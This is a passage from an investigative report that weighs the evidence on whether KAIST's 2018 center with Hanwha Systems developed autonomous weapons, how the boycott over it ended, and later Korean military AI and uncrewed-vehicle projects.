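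All this is good evidence that the center embarrassed KAIST, but weak evidence that KAIST was building autonomous weapons. A university facing a boycott has reason to hide an awkward partner and two awkward project titles even if the projects are ordinary military software. KAIST's denial is also weak evidence that it was not building such weapons, because it would have denied the accusation even if it were true. It was in much the same position as Samsung Techwin and South Korea, which, according to an argument in *The South Korean Sentry*, could not have admitted to an autonomous function in the sentry robot even if it had one.

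Shin's statement matters more as a promise, because others could later hold him to it. But he did not define meaningful human control, and his promise about research covered only KAIST, so Hanwha Systems was free to put the results into its own products. KAIST could also have kept the promise while working on every project in the February list, since a tracking algorithm becomes part of a weapon only when someone connects it to one. Park reported that KAIST would keep working with Hanwha Systems and continue its defense research. A Korea Times subheading described this as a vow to develop "AI weapons," but KAIST had made no such vow.

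### The end of the boycott

Walsh welcomed "two significant concessions": KAIST would not develop autonomous weapons and would ensure meaningful human control. By Shin's account, KAIST had never planned to develop such weapons, so the first was not a concession. Meyer reported that Walsh told CNN he still had "a few question marks" about the center. Walsh consulted the other signatories, and on 6 April Crowder, citing Reuters, wrote that the boycott was over. The organizers had issued their press release by 9 April, the day the Geneva meeting began.

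In his closing statement, Walsh credited Shin with a broader promise than Shin had made. According to Defence Connect's *AI and robotics researchers drop university boycott*, Walsh was pleased that KAIST would ensure meaningful human control "of any AI-based weapon that will be developed." Shin had ruled out one kind of research at his university, but he had not said that KAIST would supervise weapons that others might develop from its work.

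None of the reports mentions anyone visiting the center, examining the contract or receiving a technical description of the projects. The signatories had asked Shin for an assurance but not for proof, and they ended the boycott because he gave that assurance. Russell told Hsu that, unless KAIST gave up the contract altogether, this was "the best we could hope for," adding that many signatories wanted to monitor KAIST's work to see whether the declaration meant anything.

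## What the record after the opening shows

Searches under the center's English and Korean names found no paper that thanks the center, no patent, and no press release announcing that the partners had met their goal for the end of 2018. Some record of this kind should exist if the center did the work its founders announced. The searches also found no notice that the partners had closed or renamed the center. Much has been published about what KAIST and Hanwha Systems did next, nearly all of it about separate agreements. Some of these agreements cover the same subjects as the center, but that is not evidence that they grew out of it.

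### Traces of the center

After the boycott, KAIST still listed the center on an undated research page, under its full English name and as part of the Institute of Security Convergence. The institute took that name in September 2021, so KAIST must have written or updated the page more than three years after the center opened. The listing doesn't prove that anyone still worked there, since a university can leave a center on such a page long after its researchers have left.

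The center may have been less active than KAIST's partnership with the ammunition maker Poongsan. The institute's chronology lists what appears to be a third phase of the Poongsan agreement in January 2021, but no renewal with Hanwha Systems. Its last entry, from November 2021, is the renaming of another research institute, so KAIST would probably have listed a new name for this center too, though it might have left out a quiet closure.

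The 2018 annual report of the KAIST Institute, the university's umbrella body for interdisciplinary research, presents six institutes, and the center is not one of them (KAIST Institute, 2018). The omission means little because the center belonged to the security institute, a separate organization.

The silence does not show that the center was idle. Military research is often secret, a company that pays for software may restrict what its partners publish, and professors usually list their department on papers. The navigation paper by Jang and colleagues, for example, may well be the center's unacknowledged work. Even KAIST's more open announcements give few details. *Opening Ceremony of Theatre Defense Research Center* (2020) names the subject, guidance and control, and the two government agencies supporting the research, but gives no budget or list of projects.

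The lack of a press release about the year-end goal is a little more informative, because Hanwha Systems readily publicizes its contracts and demonstrations. Either the partners had nothing finished to show, or they decided against publicizing their work so soon after a boycott.

### KAIST after the boycott

In June 2018 KAIST announced a new ethics subcommittee on AI. In *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI*, Jun described the subcommittee's task as studying the ethical questions AI raises, including how people can stay in control of intelligent systems. Jun linked the subcommittee to the boycott but did not quote anyone at KAIST making that link.

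Jun did not mention the subcommittee having any power to inspect or stop projects. It was also poorly placed to supervise the center, because it belonged to the KAIST Institute for Artificial Intelligence, not the security institute. The AI institute had 65 projects and 12.9 billion won in funding in 2018, and KAIST Institute listed medicine, finance, robots and drones among its applications, but not defense. There is no sign that anyone asked the subcommittee to look at the work with Hanwha Systems.

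KAIST invited Walsh, its main critic, to speak at a workshop on 21 June about the arguments for and against autonomous weapons and the UN talks on banning them. This suggests that the university was not trying to avoid the subject, although a guest lecture is also an easy way to repair a reputation. In the same article, Jun noted that Google had reportedly decided not to renew an AI contract with the Pentagon after almost 4,000 employees signed a petition. KAIST, by contrast, took on more military partners. It signed a memorandum with the South Korean Navy on 23 May, about six weeks after the boycott ended, and opened an AI cooperation center with the Army in March 2019.

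In 2019 KAIST also announced that it had won a place in a larger program. A sponsor had selected it to host the Future Defense Artificial Intelligence Research Center for seven years, under Yong-Man Ro, a professor of electrical engineering. The center was meant to lay the groundwork for core defense technologies and draw good researchers into the field. KAIST did not name the sponsor, but the wording of the announcement suggests a government program. The center is easy to confuse with the 2018 one, but KAIST mentioned no connection between them and no role for Hanwha Systems.

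In the same announcement, KAIST reported a six-year, 3.6 billion won laboratory, led by Hyun Myung, for groups of unmanned vehicles. In 2018 Myung was developing a drone that clings to skyscrapers to clean and inspect them, so a professor's earlier research does not reliably show whether a new project is military. KAIST said nothing about human control for either the center or the laboratory.

Engineers could apply Shin's assurance about meaningful human control only if someone turned it into rules they could follow, and no such rules from KAIST are known. Turning it into such rules may be harder than the assurance suggested. In 2024 Jeon Woo-jeong, a legal scholar at KAIST, wrote in *Nature Electronics* about the difficulty of putting principles for military AI into practice by technical means, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Military AI Concerns' Professor Jeon Woo-jeong of KAIST,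 First Korean Legal Scholar*.

### New agreements between the partners

In August 2020 Hanwha Systems signed a memorandum with KAIST's Graduate School of AI. Under the terms Lee reported in *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*, for three years the partners would look for research projects and run trials of the company's AI platform, HAiQV, and the company would favor the school's students for internships and jobs. This is close to the modest role KAIST had claimed in April 2018, which was to educate researchers and give advice.

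Lee mentioned neither weapons nor the 2018 center. Leaving out the center is odd if it was active, since it would have been the obvious place for joint AI projects. But the graduate school and the security institute are different parts of KAIST and may have made their own arrangements.

Hanwha Systems also looked for AI research elsewhere. In 2019 it set up a joint center with Korea University's engineering college, The Asia Business Daily reported. Kim and Ko's infrared drone tracker came from joint work by that university and the company, so at least some of the company's object-tracking research was done with a partner other than KAIST.

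Hanwha's relationship with KAIST still continued. In 2021, KAIST announced that Hanwha would invest 10 billion won in a joint space center, and the president of Hanwha Systems attended the signing (*Signed with Hanwha Space Hub for Space Research Center*). In July 2025, Hanwha Systems signed a memorandum on self-reliance in defense AI with more than ten universities and AI companies, including KAIST, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*.

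Hanwha Systems is also a partner in a research center for AI in electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radar and radio and protecting one's own. Chen's *KAI Sets Up Artificial Intelligence-Electronic Warfare Research Center* places it on the KAIST campus, in a facility of the aircraft maker Korea Aerospace Industries. Venture Square's *Pungjin Opens AI-Electromagnetic Warfare Specialized Research Center* lists KAIST as another partner.

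KAIST meanwhile became more open about its defense research. In 2023 its president attended the opening of a laboratory with Hanwha Aerospace, a sister company of Hanwha Systems, to develop self-driving military vehicles for rough ground, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*. Two years later KAIST announced plans for a "Defense Autonomous Systems Research Center" with the missile maker LIG Nex1, as The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate on Establishment and Operation* reported. The 2018 center had a milder name, but KAIST had removed the notice of it from its website.

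### Command systems

In November 2020 Hanwha Systems announced that a body under the Agency for Defense Development had chosen it as preferred negotiating partner for a battlefield recognition service, with a budget of 15 billion won (then about $13 million) over four years. Yang described this in *Hanwha Systems Develops Korea's First Defense AI Advisor* as the first project to actively apply AI to South Korea's military command systems. If that is right, the center had not given the armed forces a working AI command system by the end of 2018. It may still have produced a laboratory version that helped the company win the later project.

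The service was to collect information from the battlefield and give commanders statistical analyses from an "AI staff officer." The company planned to build on it with software that would propose operations suited to the size of the unit, the commander's rank and the type of operation. In Yang's account, commanders make the decisions, but Yang does not explain how much time they would have or how they could check the advice.

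Kim Yeon-cheol, by then the company's chief executive, described the project as a step in the "advancement of weapon systems," although the product was advice for commanders. Chang's similar phrase at the 2018 opening may therefore have been company language for military equipment in general. That possibility makes the phrase weaker evidence that the center was meant to build weapons in the narrow sense.

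A larger project followed in 2026. 강 (2026) reports in the Electronic Times article *242억원 '국방 특화 LLM' 사업 한화·네이버클라우드 컨소시엄 우협 선정* that the defense ministry chose a consortium of Hanwha Systems and Naver Cloud as preferred bidder for a 24.2 billion won command-and-control project. The work was to run from September 2026 to February 2030. The consortium would build large language models for the military and combine text, images, video, speech, sensor readings and radar data. A second part would collect and standardize data from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other bodies to train the models.

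The ministry wants the models to help understand the battlefield situation, assess threats and generate possible responses. Assessing threats comes close to selecting targets, and a response could be an attack. 강 did not report who would have to approve an attack, and did not mention KAIST. In early August the consortium was still only the preferred bidder, so this is evidence of what the ministry wants, not of anything the company had built.

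### Undersea vehicles

In June 2021 Hanwha Systems announced that it would develop a swarm of uncrewed submarines to search for people and wrecks after accidents at sea, as part of a consortium that included KAIST. A state institute for marine technology led the project. Woo reported in *Hanwha Systems Begins Development of 'Swarm Search Autonomous Unmanned Submarine'* that the project was worth 25 billion won and was due to finish in 2025.

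Hanwha Systems was to write the software for navigating and controlling the swarm, build the sonar, and send live video to a control center. Operators were to control the vehicles in real time. The company also planned to reduce position errors with error models from its earlier uncrewed submarines. That work overlaps with the KAIST–Hanwha center's navigation project, but Woo did not mention the KAIST–Hanwha center or say what KAIST would contribute. No report has been found that the consortium finished the vehicles.

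In November 2023, Hanwha Systems agreed to build a prototype of an extra-large uncrewed submarine for about 25 billion won by August 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Begins Development of Future Navy's Core 'Extra-Large Unmanned Underwater Vehicle'*. This submarine is closer to the "mega-scale" vehicles in KAIST's 2018 list, and much closer to a weapon. It is planned to carry payloads "for weapon operation," and the missions for such vehicles include long-range surveillance and laying mines. The Agency for Defense Development leads the project, and Hanwha Systems' partner is the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean. The article does not mention KAIST.

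The prototype is meant to carry out long missions autonomously but also to accept remote commands. The report does not explain whether the prototype could use a weapon while out of contact, a question Walsh raised in 2018. If a submarine lays mines where an officer has ordered, it does not select a target itself, but the mines later explode when a ship comes near. There is no evidence that Hanwha Systems used KAIST's navigation research in this vehicle.

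In August 2026 Hanwha Systems demonstrated a minehunting system at a naval base in Busan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Unveils Full Lineup of AI-Based Unmanned Maritime Systems*, which was based on the company's announcement. The exercise began with a typed instruction to plan a search for mines at the site of an explosion. A large language model produced routes and tasks, and an uncrewed reconnaissance boat, a military drone and a crewed minehunter set out. An uncrewed submarine from the boat then followed the plan to search the seabed on its own, and its data went to an automatic mine detection system.

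A control center on land operated the uncrewed vessels by satellite. Any orders to the submerged vehicle presumably went through the boat. People started the mission and could supervise it, but the company did not say whether anyone checked the plan before the vessels left. Hanwha Systems also deployed an uncrewed 30-ton combat boat that it had introduced in June, but The Asia Business Daily did not describe any use of its weapons. Mine hunting is the kind of military robotics Walsh had endorsed. There is again no mention of KAIST.

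Hanwha Systems chose another member of the 2021 consortium, the Korea Institute of Robot Convergence, for its next laboratory on uncrewed vessels. Shin Yeong-bin of the news site Edaily reported that they opened it in Pohang in July 2026.

### Aircraft training and object recognition

The training project has no clear successor. The nearest match is a 2020 project with the company Navworks to add AI agents to online military training, listed in KAIST's survey of research centers, *연구센터 현황조사* (2026). KAIST's long-standing Center for AI Research ran the project, which had no announced connection with aircraft or Hanwha Systems. The researchers and Navworks later won a police project on training to respond to terrorist attacks.

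For object recognition, the mine detection system from the Busan demonstration is the closest thing Hanwha Systems has shown in use, though the targets it identifies are mines. The company has not linked it to the 2018 center.

### The defense ministry's regional centers

By 2026 the defense ministry was itself organizing research on several of the same subjects. In April 2024 it had established a center to oversee military AI, according to The Korea Times' *Korea launches research center in defense artificial intelligence* (2024). On 12 October 2026 it opened the first of five regional centers in Pangyo, south of Seoul, where Ajou University will help train robots for work such as clearing mines and disposing of bombs. Jhoo (2026) reported the plans for the other four in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*.

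KAIST is to support the center in its home city, Daejeon. That center will work on agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The ministry has assigned the two subjects that most worried critics in 2018 to other sites. Researchers in Yongsan, in central Seoul, will use classified data to work on command and control, and those in Yangjae, in the south of the city, will work on automated target recognition for the Air Force. The fifth center, in Busan, will handle maritime logistics.

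This does not stop KAIST from working on either subject, since an AI agent could schedule fuel deliveries or prepare a list of targets. Jhoo did not specify any projects for Daejeon, any role for Hanwha Systems or any rules on human control.
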